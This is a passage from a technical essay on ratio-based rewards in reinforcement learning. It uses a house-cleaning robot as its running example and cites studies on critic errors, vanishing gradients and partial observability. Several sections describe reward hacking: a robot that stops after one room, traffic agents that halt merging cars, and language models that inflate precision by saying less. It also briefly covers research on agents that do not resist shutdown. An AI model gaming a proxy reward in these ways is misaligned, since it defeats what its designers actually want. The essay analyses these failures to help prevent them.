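trials of each action. With g = 1/D, this is 8σ²D². If σ is 0.3, the robot needs 72 trials at D = 10 and 7,200 at D = 100, and even then it would rank the two actions wrongly about 2% of the time.

The square comes from assuming that σ stays the same as D grows, which is sometimes wrong. Noise that affects only a fixed number of rooms shrinks along with the reward. Independent luck in every room lies in between, because the fraction of successes varies less when there are more rooms:

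| Source of noise | Standard deviation of the score | Trials at D = 10 | Trials at D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor that misreads the final score | 0.3 | 72 | 7,200 |
| Each room ends up clean with probability 0.5 | 0.5/√D | 20 | 200 |
| Luck that adds or removes about three clean rooms | 3/D | 72 | 72 |

A second reward term that isn't divided by D, such as a penalty for bumping into furniture, also adds noise of a fixed size to the return.

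*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) explains that errors averaging zero can still make the choice of action unstable when the gap is small, because the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. The agent's choices also determine what data it collects. A robot that often waits at D = 100 by mistake gathers fewer examples of what cleaning there achieves, so it may correct the mistake more slowly than the formula suggests.

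### When a small reward does no harm

If the designer instead divides every reward in every state by 100, and the critic's errors and the noise shrink by the same factor, the ratios of g to 2ε and of g to σ stay the same. The robot then makes the same choices and needs the same number of trials as before.

*POISE* (2026), which presents a method for making actor-critic controllers act more smoothly, proves part of this. If the rewards and the critic's predictions are both multiplied by c, the critic's targets are multiplied by c and its squared-error loss by c². The proof covers only the loss and doesn't guarantee that training follows the same course. However, when van Seijen and colleagues made all rewards 100 times larger, the results barely changed.

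For SAC, a popular actor-critic algorithm, the proof also requires the designer to scale the temperature by c. The temperature is the weight of the bonus SAC gives the agent for keeping its choices random. Scaling it matters because SAC's ideal policy chooses between two actions with odds of e^(g/temperature). At a temperature of 0.05, a robot with a gap of 0.1 cleans with probability 0.88, but with a gap of 0.01 that probability falls to 0.55, even if the robot's value estimates are perfect.

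Many designers automatically adjust for the overall size of the reward. The agent in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a running estimate of its discounted return and uses it to scale the reward to unit variance. A single scale like this can correct a reward that is too small everywhere, but not one that is a hundred times smaller in some states than in others.

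### One network for large and small gaps

A critic usually learns by minimising its average squared error over a mixture of states, some with few rooms found and some with many. An error of 0.03 contributes 0.0009 to this average whether the gap in that state is 0.1 or 0.01. Minimising the loss may therefore give a shared network errors of similar size in every state, as the argument assumes, even though choosing correctly at D = 100 requires an error ten times smaller than at D = 10.

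Van Seijen and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for their results on the chain of 50 states, but say it needs further experiments. Their agent's function could represent the true values exactly, so a lack of capacity can't explain the failures. The agent did well at every discount factor when it stored each state separately. When larger groups of neighbouring states shared parameters, the failures began at higher discount factors.

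However, their gaps varied far more than the robot's might. In a deterministic version of the chain, the gap shrinks by the discount factor with every step away from the reward. Over 49 steps, the largest gap is about 175 times the smallest with a discount factor of 0.9, and more than 500 trillion times the smallest with a discount factor of 0.5. For a robot that finds up to 100 rooms, 1/D varies by a factor of 100. The milder cases are therefore the relevant ones for the robot, and the failures at very low discount factors are weak evidence about it.

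Small gaps are common in deep reinforcement learning even without a ratio. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent trained on the video game Seaquest that had an average action value of 15 and an average gap of 0.04. Such a network has to learn one large number that all the actions share, plus the tiny differences between actions. The researchers added a layer that makes the shared part easier to learn. Across 57 Atari games, agents with this layer learned faster and scored better overall, and in most games the gap grew relative to the size of the values.

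This seems to conflict with van Seijen and colleagues' finding that adding 100 to every value made little difference. But their agent used a simple linear function and updated every state in turn, whereas the Atari agents trained deep networks on the states they encountered. Nagarajan and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation for the larger gaps, so the better scores may have another cause. The robot's case is also less extreme than the Seaquest agent's, since a gap of 0.01 is 2% of a value of 0.5, compared with about 0.3% in Seaquest.

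A robot that kept an exact table would avoid the problem of sharing. Its estimate for each state would depend only on that state's data and the values of the states that follow, and with enough trials the error would fall below half of any positive gap. *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (2020) defines a problem's optimality gap as the smallest difference in value between a best action and a worse one in any state. It cites a result that when this gap is positive, the total reward a table-based learner loses through mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the training time. The robot can therefore succeed with a table, but if its noise has a fixed size, it may need thousands of trials for each choice at D = 100.

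### What happens to the policy gradient

A small reward also slows an agent that adjusts its policy directly. Suppose the robot cleans with probability p and otherwise waits, and that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the parameter it adjusts. The gradient of its expected reward with respect to x is p(1 − p)g. At p = 0.5, this is 0.025 when D = 10 and 0.0025 when D = 100. Even with exact gradients, at a learning rate of 1, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 130 updates when D = 10 and 1,330 when D = 100, because the number of updates grows in proportion to D.

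Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this for language models. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward over the outputs that the model would produce for a given input. Then

size of the gradient ≤ 6·L·J·σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output and J measures how strongly the model's scores for possible next words respond to its parameters. If σ falls by a factor of 100, the upper limit falls by a factor of about 22. The limit applies whether the average reward is good or bad, so a model can be stuck far from the best behaviour with almost no gradient.

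Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by a running measure of its recent gradients. If all rewards become 100 times smaller, the gradients and the divisor shrink by the same factor, and the policy learns as before. However, Adam does not correct for differences between states in the same batch. If one state contributes 0.1 to the gradient of a shared parameter and another contributes 0.01, Adam rescales their sum, so the first state still counts ten times as much as the second. Razin and colleagues make this point about inputs with a small reward spread, and they saw the problem in their main experiments even though they used Adam.

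Adam may not fully correct for even a uniformly small reward when it trains a critic. Its updates keep their usual size when the values the critic has to fit shrink from about 1 to about 0.01, so a learning rate that suits the larger values can be too large for the smaller ones.

To see how often the gradient vanishes, the researchers trained GPT-2 and T5, two older language models, on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many inputs had a low average reward and a spread near zero. In two of those three, the initial spread of an input's reward correlated with how much reinforcement learning changed that reward (0.48 and 0.46). The correlations for supervised training on correct answers were 0.05 and 0.16. Reinforcement learning also did worse relative to supervised training in datasets where more inputs had low, nearly constant rewards.

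These correlations could have another cause, since a model that rarely produces a good answer also gets poor estimates of the gradient. The researchers therefore ran a second set of experiments on classification tasks with few possible answers, where they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each model to spread its guesses over several labels. Then they rewarded a single label with 1 and all others with −1. For some inputs, the model had learned to avoid the rewarded label. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed for reinforcement learning grows at least as fast as 1/σ², compared with ln(1/σ) for supervised training.

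However, the spread in these tasks is small for a different reason than the robot's. The right label earned a clearly higher reward, but the model almost never chose it. The robot may try cleaning half the time, but its reward differs little whether it cleans or not. The limit on the gradient applies to both cases, but the 1/σ² result does not apply to the robot, because the robot in the calculation above needs time proportional to 1/g when it has exact gradients.

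The remedies differ too. A short phase of supervised training helped the language models by making good answers more likely, while a higher learning rate and two standard ways of making their outputs more varied did not help. On one dataset, a supervised phase with 1% of the inputs and 40% of the usual training steps led to 96% of the reward reached after the full phase. Showing the robot how to clean might give it a good starting policy, but cleaning a room at D = 100 would still earn only 0.01.

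In later work on reward models, Razin and colleagues found, across several reward models, that the variance of the reward before training correlated at 0.98 with how much that reward rose in the first pass through the data. The variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in the true objective, while accuracy on the model's own outputs correlated at −0.28 with that rise. Early in training, some imperfect rewards improved the true objective faster than training on the true objective itself. The comparison covered few reward models, all on a common scale, so it provides little evidence about rewards that are simply small.

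### A hundred rooms, one at a time

The gain payment, ΔN/D, makes the imbalance within a single episode easy to see. A robot that cleans each of 100 rooms as it finds it receives 1 for the first room, 1/2 for the second and 1/100 for the last, which adds up to about 5.19:

| Rooms | Total payment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2.93 | 56% |
| 11–50 | 1.57 | 30% |
| 51–90 | 0.58 | 11% |
| 91–100 | 0.10 | 2% |

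If the robot cleaned the first 50 rooms and then only searched, it would still collect 87% of the reward, although its score would fall from 1 to 0.5. A designer who watched only the training reward might think the robot had almost finished learning.

The value the critic must predict also shrinks. Without discounting, the expected return is 5.19 before the first room, 2.26 after ten rooms and 0.10 after ninety. A prediction error of 0.03 is 0.6% of the first figure and 29% of the last.

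### When the denominator falls

Some rewards divide by the amount of work left. Suppose the robot starts with 100 dirty rooms, and for cleaning each room it earns 1 divided by the number still dirty, counting that room. It earns 0.01 for the first room and 1 for the last. The total is again 5.19, but now the last ten rooms account for 56% of it and the first ten for 2%.

The imbalance is larger in the critic's loss, because the loss squares the errors. If the critic's error at each step is proportional to the payment, the last room accounts for 61% of the summed squared error over the episode. The last ten rooms account for 95%, and the first ten for less than 0.1%. Updates that correct the critic's estimates for the last few rooms can disturb what the network has learned about the others.

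*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains one critic on many rewards at once, gives the same warning about rewards of different scales. Its experiments showed no extra instability, but their rewards mostly stayed within a limited range, and the underlying algorithms already had ways of handling differences in scale.

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) measured how noise affects a critic for language models. It shows that the expected squared gradient for a prompt is proportional to the squared prediction error plus the variance of the return. The prediction error shrinks as the critic learns, but the variance remains, so prompts with variable returns increasingly dominate the gradient. The measured gradients showed this pattern, more strongly later in training. Dividing each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its returns largely removed it. The full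 method, which includes two other changes, beat standard training by 15% on a coding task, 2% on mathematics and 9% on search. These figures compare single runs, so the differences, especially the smallest, could be due to chance.

With a falling denominator, the noise also reaches the early states. Suppose the robot has time for the last room in only half of its trials. The return from every earlier state then varies by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Learning from whole returns whether an early action worth 0.01 was a good idea would take 20,000 trials, according to the formula above. A critic that learns one step at a time can avoid some of this noise if it predicts the later values well.

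The last reward also causes trouble the first time the robot earns it. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) describes a method that keeps rescaling the critic's targets to a mean of zero and a variance of one. The paper warns that if the running statistics adapt too slowly, a target much larger than all earlier ones can cause an update big enough to harm learning. The method limits how large a rescaled target can be. But it divides all targets by the same number, so the last room still counts for 100 times as much as the first.

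A falling denominator can also change which behavior is optimal. Suppose one plan always cleans 90 rooms, while another cleans either 80 or 100 with equal probability. Both average 90 rooms, but the reliable plan earns a reward of 2.26 and the gamble earns 3.39, because the reward per room rises steeply as the last rooms are cleaned. If the designer cares about the average number of clean rooms, this reward has the wrong optimum. A better critic would not fix that, because it would lead the robot to choose the gamble more consistently.

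He, He and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the divisor experimentally, in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They trained a language model to answer a question only if its chance of being right exceeded a target p stated in the prompt. A correct answer earned 1, declining to answer earned 0, and a wrong answer lost p/(1 − p). As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the denominator 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the penalty rises from 1 to 9. Under this reward, the best policy is to answer exactly when the chance of being right is above p.

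Multiplying all three rewards by 1 − p leaves that policy unchanged and keeps the penalty below 1, but it did change how well the model learned. With the original rewards, prompts with a high p could dominate the gradient and destabilise training. With the smaller rewards, the model had more trouble learning when to decline. He and colleagues got good results by starting with the original rewards and gradually moving to the smaller ones. The share of questions the model declined then rose from about 19% at p = 0.1 to 49% at p = 0.9, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

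That is good evidence that dividing a reward by different amounts in different situations can affect learning without affecting the optimum. But p is fixed for each prompt, and the model can't change it. None of the experiments described here changes only the denominator within an episode, so the robot's figures are derived from stated assumptions about error and noise. A direct test could start one robot at 5/10 and another at 50/100, give both the same five dirty rooms within reach and the same closed doors, and compare how many episodes each needs before it cleans reliably. Repeating the comparison with a table in place of the network would show how much of any difference comes from sharing parameters.

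## Why the same action earns different rewards

A changing denominator causes another problem, even if every reward is large enough to learn from. The robot can clean the same room in the same way twice and receive different rewards, because the reward also depends on N and D. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) calls a reward function Markovian if the reward depends only on the agent's current state and action. The change payment is Markovian when the state includes N and D. When the robot observes only the room in front of it, the reward also depends on its history, and the usual convergence guarantees no longer apply.

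### Size and sign

As the robot goes from ten rooms found to a hundred, the reward for cleaning a room falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues describe a similar problem in the video game StarCraft in *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies* (2016). They rewarded an agent for the damage it inflicted minus the damage it suffered. Both amounts depend on how many units are still fighting, so the rewards shrink as the battle goes on. They warned that this biases learning towards the large early rewards, so they divided the return at each state by a scale such as the number of units left.

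The reward can also change sign. By the formula for the change in a ratio, a series of steps raises F only if ΔN is greater than F·ΔD. Suppose a door opens onto two dirty rooms and the robot has time to clean only one of them:

| Record so far | Record afterwards | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2/10 = 0.20 | 3/12 = 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 5/10 = 0.50 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 0 |
| 9/10 = 0.90 | 10/12 = 0.83 | −0.07 |

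The house gains one clean room in all three cases, but the robot with the highest ratio loses reward for it. The threshold is the robot's own ratio, which rises as the robot improves. A robot that learned to open such doors when its ratio was around 0.2 has to learn to leave them closed by the time its ratio reaches 0.9.

The penalty for finding a single room rises too, from 0.018 at 2/10 to 0.082 at 9/10, although the robot searches exactly as before.

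### Order and delay

Suppose the robot has cleaned 5 of 10 rooms, and it now cleans one known room and finds one new one. It ends at 6/11 whichever it does first, but its total reward can depend on the order:

| Total reward | Clean, then search | Search, then clean |
|---|---|---|
| Gain payment | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| Change payment, γ = 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Change payment, γ = 0.9 | 0.051 | 0.036 |

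Only the undiscounted change payment treats the two orders alike.

*ProCredit* (2026), which gives AI agents credit for progress through a task, calls a related effect of discounting the "length tax". An extra turn that leaves the state unchanged delays every later reward by one turn, so two agents that both complete the task can receive different credit. Discounting shortened the agents' runs at all three levels of difficulty. This may suit a designer who wants speed, but one who only cares about the final ratio has no reason to prefer one order over another.

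Delay causes a different problem when the robot must lower its ratio before it can raise it. Suppose the robot is at 8/10 and opens a door to five dirty rooms. Its ratio drops to 8/15, so it immediately receives −0.267. Each room it then cleans earns 0.067, and if it cleans all five it ends at 13/15, a net gain of 0.067. An accurate critic would credit opening the door with the rewards that follow. But a robot that still wastes many of its steps might clean only three of the five and end at 11/15, below where it started. At that stage of training, it would be right to leave the door shut. By the time it could clean all five, it might have stopped opening the door. Discounting makes this worse. With γ = 0.9, opening the door and cleaning all five rooms has a return of −0.02, so even a perfect learner would leave the door shut.

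Nägele and colleagues studied a small problem of this kind in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent moved left or right among states with different costs, or stayed put, and had to pass through higher-cost states to reach the lowest-cost one. One version of the agent was rewarded whenever the cost fell and penalized whenever it rose. Another was rewarded only for reaching a new lowest cost, with no penalty for temporary increases, and it learned much faster. On a larger task, simplifying diagrams of quantum processes, the version with penalties needed about twice as many training steps to reach the best performance. The penalties may not explain the whole difference, because the rewards without penalties also gave less noisy gradients in the small problem.

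This remedy wouldn't work for the cleaning robot. If it were rewarded for the highest ratio it had reached so far, it would earn the full reward after cleaning its first room, when the ratio is 1/1, and nothing it did afterward could earn more.

### A critic that cannot see the denominator

Suppose the robot has one step left and a dirty room in front of it, but its observation leaves out N and D. D is 10 in half of these cases and 100 in the other half. Cleaning is therefore worth either 0.1 or 0.01, but the critic must give one estimate for both. A critic that minimises squared error learns the average, 0.055, which is wrong by 0.045 in both cases. More data can't correct this, and neither can a table that stores an exact value for each observation, because both cases share the same entry.

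The error does no harm if the only alternative is to wait, which earns zero, because an estimate of 0.055 still favors cleaning. But suppose the robot can also spend its last step returning to its charger, for a fixed reward of 0.03. It should clean when D is 10 and return to the charger when D is 100, for an average of 0.065. A robot that can't see D must use the same estimate in both cases. Since 0.055 is more than 0.03, it always cleans, and averages 0.055.

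An actor-critic robot has a further problem, because it judges each action against the critic's prediction. If the charger is again removed and the robot cleans or waits with equal probability, its average return at D = 100 is 0.005. A critic that receives D as an input predicts this value, and each update then raises the policy's parameter by 0.0025 (at a learning rate of 1), whether the robot cleaned or waited. A critic that doesn't receive D predicts 0.0275, the average over both denominators. When the robot cleans, its return of 0.01 is below this prediction, so the update lowers the parameter by 0.009. When it waits, the update raises the parameter by 0.014. The average update is still 0.0025, so the robot learns in the right direction, but the updates now vary by several times their mean.

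This cancellation depends on learning from whole returns. A critic that learns one step at a time uses its own estimate of the next state's value as part of its target, so an error in that estimate spreads to earlier states and can push the policy in the wrong direction.

Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, calculated how much harm this can do in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. An agent tries to hold a moving quantity near zero at little cost, while a second quantity, which it can't observe, keeps disturbing the first. Its policy is a single number, the gain, which sets how hard it pushes back. Not observing the second quantity does little harm in itself, since the cost at the best gain, 1.65, is only 10.4% higher than the ideal controller's. But for an actor-critic learner that looks one step ahead, the expected updates reach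 zero only at a gain of 24.8, where the cost is 35% higher than at the best gain.

The critic causes this because it has no term for the hidden quantity behind the persistent disturbances, so it attributes them to the quantity it observes. At the best gain, it estimates the upward curvature of costs at 16.7, about fifteen times the true value of 1.11. In simulations, all six learners that started at the best gain moved away from it, reaching a gain of about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps. Gözel doesn't prove that they would eventually reach 24.8.

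Looking further ahead solved most of the problem. A parameter called λ sets how far the learner relies on observed rewards before it substitutes the critic's estimate. The calculated excess cost fell from about a third to about 1% when λ rose from 0.98 to 0.99. Gözel then trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, and found the same pattern:

| Median cost (best policy without memory: 0.220) | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
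|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the latest observation | 0.318 | 0.234 |
| Agent sees the last 32 observations | 0.317 | 0.227 |

The 32 observations held enough information to estimate the hidden quantity, but they made almost no difference.

The percentages don't apply to the robot, because Gözel's hidden quantity disturbs the agent's motion rather than dividing its reward. The advice about looking ahead may apply in part. In Gözel's calculations, the learner had to look ahead roughly two to three times as long as the hidden quantity's influence lasted. A robot's denominator D never falls during an episode, so by that rule the robot would have to learn from noisy returns that run to the end of the episode.

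Ordinary Q-learning can fail in even simpler settings. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026), in *Commit to the Bit*, tested it on a corridor where the agent should always go right. Doing so earns a total reward of 0, while leaving on the left earns −1. The states inside the corridor looked identical to the agent but had different values, and Q-learning made no progress even in a very short corridor. A modified version, which sticks to one action until the observation changes, quickly found the best policy. This works in the corridor because the same action is right in all the states that look alike. In the charger example, however, no method could do better than 0.055 without more information about D.

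### How the average moves during training

The two denominators won't stay equally likely. Eberhard and colleagues explain that the estimate with the smallest squared error weights each hidden state by how often the policy visits it. The critic's estimate for cleaning is 0.091 if D is 10 in 90% of the robot's visits, and 0.019 if D is 100 in 90% of them. As the robot learns to search well, the estimate moves from 0.091 towards 0.019, so the critic has to keep revising it even though the rewards for D = 10 and D = 100 have not changed.

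*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) proves a general form of this for POMDPs, which are decision problems in which the agent sees only part of the state. The values that Q-learning converges to in these problems depend on the policy that gathers the data, which isn't the case when the agent sees the full state. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) analyses a modified form of Q-learning whose limit also depends on the long-run behaviour of that policy. These convergence results require that behaviour to settle down, but a learning robot keeps changing its policy in response to its own estimates.

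The estimates and the policy can then keep changing in response to each other. Suppose the charger is available again, and the robot searches for more rooms only when it rates cleaning above 0.03. While D is usually 10, it rates cleaning at 0.091, so it searches more until D is usually 100. The estimate then falls to 0.019, and the robot goes to the charger and stops searching. The few rooms it still cleans as experiments now earn a reward of 0.1, so the estimate rises and the cycle repeats. The estimate crosses 0.03 when about 22% of the visits have D = 10. Depending on how quickly the critic and the policy adapt, the robot may settle near that point or keep oscillating around it.

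In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) saw learning stall in this way when the time left in the episode was hidden from the agent. They trained PPO agents on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time in the observation. With γ = 0.99, the agents without it often kept up at first and then levelled off. Pardo and colleagues explain that in some tasks, agents reached the time limit more often as they improved, so states that looked alike began to give inconsistent returns. In a pole-balancing task, the critic that observed the remaining time learned that the expected return falls as time runs out, while the other critic learned a constant estimate.

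With γ = 1, the agents that couldn't observe the remaining time often did far worse. Rewards for each change in the score add up to the final score only at γ = 1, so a designer who uses them should include the remaining time in the robot's observations, along with N and D.

A reward that depends on hidden history doesn't always cause trouble. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) hid the history on purpose in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They wanted agents with no preference about when they are shut down, so that the agents would not resist shutdown. Their agents collected coins in small grids and could press a button to delay shutdown. They played each grid for 32 episodes in a row. A coin of value c earned c/m multiplied by a factor, where m is the most the agent could collect in an episode of the length it had chosen. The factor shrank each time the agent chose the same length again.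 With two lengths available, after ten episodes the same coin could earn 0.59 or 1.69 times c/m, depending on earlier choices that the agent could not see. If the agent had seen them, it could have alternated between the lengths instead of choosing at random.

Cullen and colleagues expected this might make the critic's values oscillate and training unstable, but both of their actor-critic algorithms learned well. On new grids, the agents collected 74% of the coin value available for the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for agents trained on the plain value of the coins, and learned about as quickly. The hidden factor probably did little harm because it is the same for every coin in a round once the agent has chosen a length, so it doesn't change which route of that length is best. A hidden D can be more harmful because it can change whether the robot should search at all.

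### Showing the agent N and D

Once the observation includes N and D, the critic can learn 0.1 for one case and 0.01 for the other, and the average no longer changes with the policy. But the reward at D = 100 is still only 0.01, so the network's errors can hide it as easily as before.

The closest experiment is in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023), which studied a common exploration bonus, β/√n. Here β sets the size of the bonus and n is the number of times the agent has visited a place, so the denominator grows with each visit. The bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first, and agents normally can't see n. The researchers left the bonus unchanged and added the visit counts to the observation. In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions, PPO and another actor-critic algorithm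 came close to the best possible score only when they could see the counts. The counts also helped agents with a built-in memory, which could in principle have learned to count.

This is good evidence for showing an agent the denominator, but the counts also record where the agent has been, so the agents may have explored better because they had that record rather than because the rewards had become predictable. A comparison with an earlier method, which trains one policy to explore and another to complete the task, gave mixed results. On the hardest version of a test called DeepSea, the agent with counts scored 0.42 and the earlier method scored 0.10 when both used Q-learning with a neural network. With one of the actor-critic algorithms, the earlier method usually did better.

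The exact counts helped these agents, while giving Gözel's agents 32 past observations made almost no difference. The experiments differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that giving the robot N and D directly would work better than having a network infer them from past camera images.

If the finished robot won't be able to measure N and D, the designer can still give them to the critic, which is needed only during training. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) proves that a linear critic with access to the full state avoids the error terms caused by different states looking alike. The policy still can't see D, so it can't choose the charger only when D is 100.

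### When the rewards ought to vary

A designer who wants the highest final ratio could argue that these varying rewards are correct. Cleaning one more room does add less to the score when the robot has found more rooms.

Many other tasks have this property. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone that surveys gorilla nests, where a location is worth less once the drone has covered the area around it. In another example, an agent has to collect a fixed number of items from each group, and extra items are worth nothing. A fixed reward for each location or item would be wrong in both tasks. The paper's algorithm rewards each step for what it adds to the total, as the change payment does, and it worked well on tasks from wildlife monitoring to car racing.

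Their guarantees don't extend to the robot's score, however, because they require that adding something never lowers the total, and that it adds less the more the agent already has. Finding a room lowers N/D, which violates the first condition. The score also violates the second, because the loss shrinks as rooms accumulate. With five rooms cleaned, finding the eleventh room lowers the score by 0.045, and finding the hundred-and-first lowers it by only 0.0005. Even for objectives that meet both conditions, Prajapat and colleagues proved that, under common assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always come within a fixed factor of the best result. *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025) adds that researchers have paid very little attention to learning with such rewards.

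The designer's reply is right about size and sign if the final ratio is what the designer wants. It is also right about delay when γ is 1, because the early penalty and the later rewards add up to the true change in the score. It doesn't justify the effects of order, because discounting and the reward for gains give different totals to robots that end with the same ratio.

The reply also concerns only which policy is best. A robot may be unable to follow that policy if it can't see N and D, and even if it can see them, it may be unable to learn the policy from differences of 0.01.

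A designer can check whether they want the ratio by comparing two outcomes. A robot that ends with 9 of 10 rooms clean scores higher than one that ends with 10 of 12, although the second has cleaned one more room. The penalty for opening the door at 9/10 was correct only if the designer agrees with that ranking. If the designer would prefer the tenth clean room, showing the robot N and D would only help it avoid the door more reliably.

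## When the agent chooses its own denominator

A robot can also learn the ratio well and still leave the house dirty, by stopping at 1/1 after its first room.

Suppose the agent has time to search a house with 20 dirty rooms. It cleans the first room, but after that it fails to clean, on average, one in twenty of the rooms it finds, perhaps because furniture blocks the way. If it searches the whole house, its expected score is (1 + 19 × 0.95)/20, or about 0.95. If it stops after the first room, its score is 1 and 19 rooms stay dirty.

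If a robot with ratio F finds one more room and cleans it with probability q, its expected score changes by (q − F)/D, where D includes the new room. With q at 0.95, the expected loss is 0.025 at 1/1 and 0.0045 at 10/10. A critic with errors of up to 0.03 can't reliably detect either loss, so a robot with a poor critic may keep searching by mistake and clean most of the house. A robot with a better critic would stop searching. A designer may therefore fail to notice that the reward favors the wrong behavior when the signal is weak, and strengthening the signal without correcting the reward may make the robot worse.

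The designer can check whether the training or the reward is at fault by comparing the trained robot with a simple hand-written policy that searches everywhere and cleans what it finds. In the example, this policy scores about 0.95. If the trained robot scores only 0.7, the training is at fault, because it missed a policy that earns more reward. If the robot scores 1 while most of the house is still dirty, the reward is at fault.

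Recording N and D separately also helps, because N/D can rise with training whether the robot is slowly learning to clean or learning to avoid rooms. N rises in the first case, but in the second the robot finds fewer rooms, and N stays flat or falls.

### Cars that never merge

In the traffic experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents with large networks raised the average speed by stopping cars on the ramp, although the designer wanted short commutes. Each agent controlled the acceleration of some of the cars and saw only the positions and speeds of those cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind them. Simulated human drivers controlled the rest, driving as fast as they could and braking when they came too close to the car in front.

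To see why stopping on the ramp earned more reward, suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with a kilometre to go. If merging slows everyone to 18 metres per second, the average speed is 18 and the average commute is 56 seconds. If the ramp car stays put, the others drive at 20 metres per second, and the average speed of all 21 cars is about 19. But if the ramp car is still there after 270 seconds, the average commute is at least 60 seconds.

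In this example the agent gives up one car to speed up twenty, and the number of cars in the average stays the same. Another of Pan and colleagues' proxies measured speed only near the merge, which makes it more like the robot's closed door. Cars that wait outside that stretch are left out of such an average, just as undiscovered rooms are left out of D. Agents trained on this proxy also did badly on the true objective.

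Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of the networks, changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. With both proxies, the true objective dropped sharply once the networks passed a certain size. A designer who had tested only small networks would have had little warning. In a separate traffic test, they fixed the network size and let the agent control acceleration more finely. The proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell, so the problem doesn't depend on network size alone.

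They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, a network with only four hidden units. For the average-speed proxy, the best of three detectors gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) shows that a designer might choose average speed as a proxy because, when people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than a reference policy earns, here typical human driving. Pan and colleagues had earlier found a negative correlation for this proxy when their own agents were driving. Both results can be right, because the correlation depends on who is driving. Similarly, a high N/D goes with many clean rooms among robots that always search the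 whole house, but it may not among robots that decide when to stop searching.

### Rewarding a language model for its share of correct claims

A language model can keep D small by saying less. A designer who wants truthful answers can use a program that splits each answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each. The reward can then be N/D, the fraction of the D claims that the search supports, which researchers call factual precision. Because the model decides how many claims to make, it can score 1 with a single safe claim.

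*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty et al., 2026) compares models retrained with five published methods. One method, FLAME, trains a model to prefer answers with a higher N/D. On 1,000 short questions, the FLAME model was right on 21.5% of the questions it attempted, compared with 18.1% for the untrained model. This ratio rose even though its numerator, the number of correct answers, fell from 34 to 32, because the model attempted only 149 questions instead of 188. The model may have learned to decline questions during an earlier, supervised stage of training, since the stage that used N/D barely changed its accuracy.

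A method called FAITH had the highest precision on requests for biographies, 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model, but it made only 0.6 claims per answer, compared with 27.6. FAITH doesn't train on N/D, but its training examples had very short answers. On a set of general instructions, most of its answers contained no claims at all, so the ratio was 0/0. FAITH's precision on that set was 0.101 if the researchers counted those answers as 0 and 0.781 if they left them out.

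### Three terms against short and irrelevant answers

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, warn that a model trained only on precision learns to write much shorter answers. Their reward for an answer is

N/(D + 1) + w₁·log(1 + N) + w₂·B

where B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards detail and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much these terms count. An answer in the wrong format earns −1.

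The researchers added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also gives the model more reason to write longer answers. With plain N/D, adding a claim that has probability q of being correct raises the expected reward only if q is greater than N/D, so a model with 10 correct claims out of 10 never gains from another. The added 1 acts like a claim that is always wrong, and it lowers the threshold to N/(D + 1). For the same answer that is 10/11, or about 0.91, so adding a claim that is 95% likely to be correct now raises the expected reward. The effect fades in longer answers, and at 50 correct claims out of 50 the threshold is 0.98.

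Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, in two stages. First they sampled ten answers to each question and trained the model to imitate the one with the highest precision. The average number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Then they used reinforcement learning with different weights. The table gives averages over six sets of test questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

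| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
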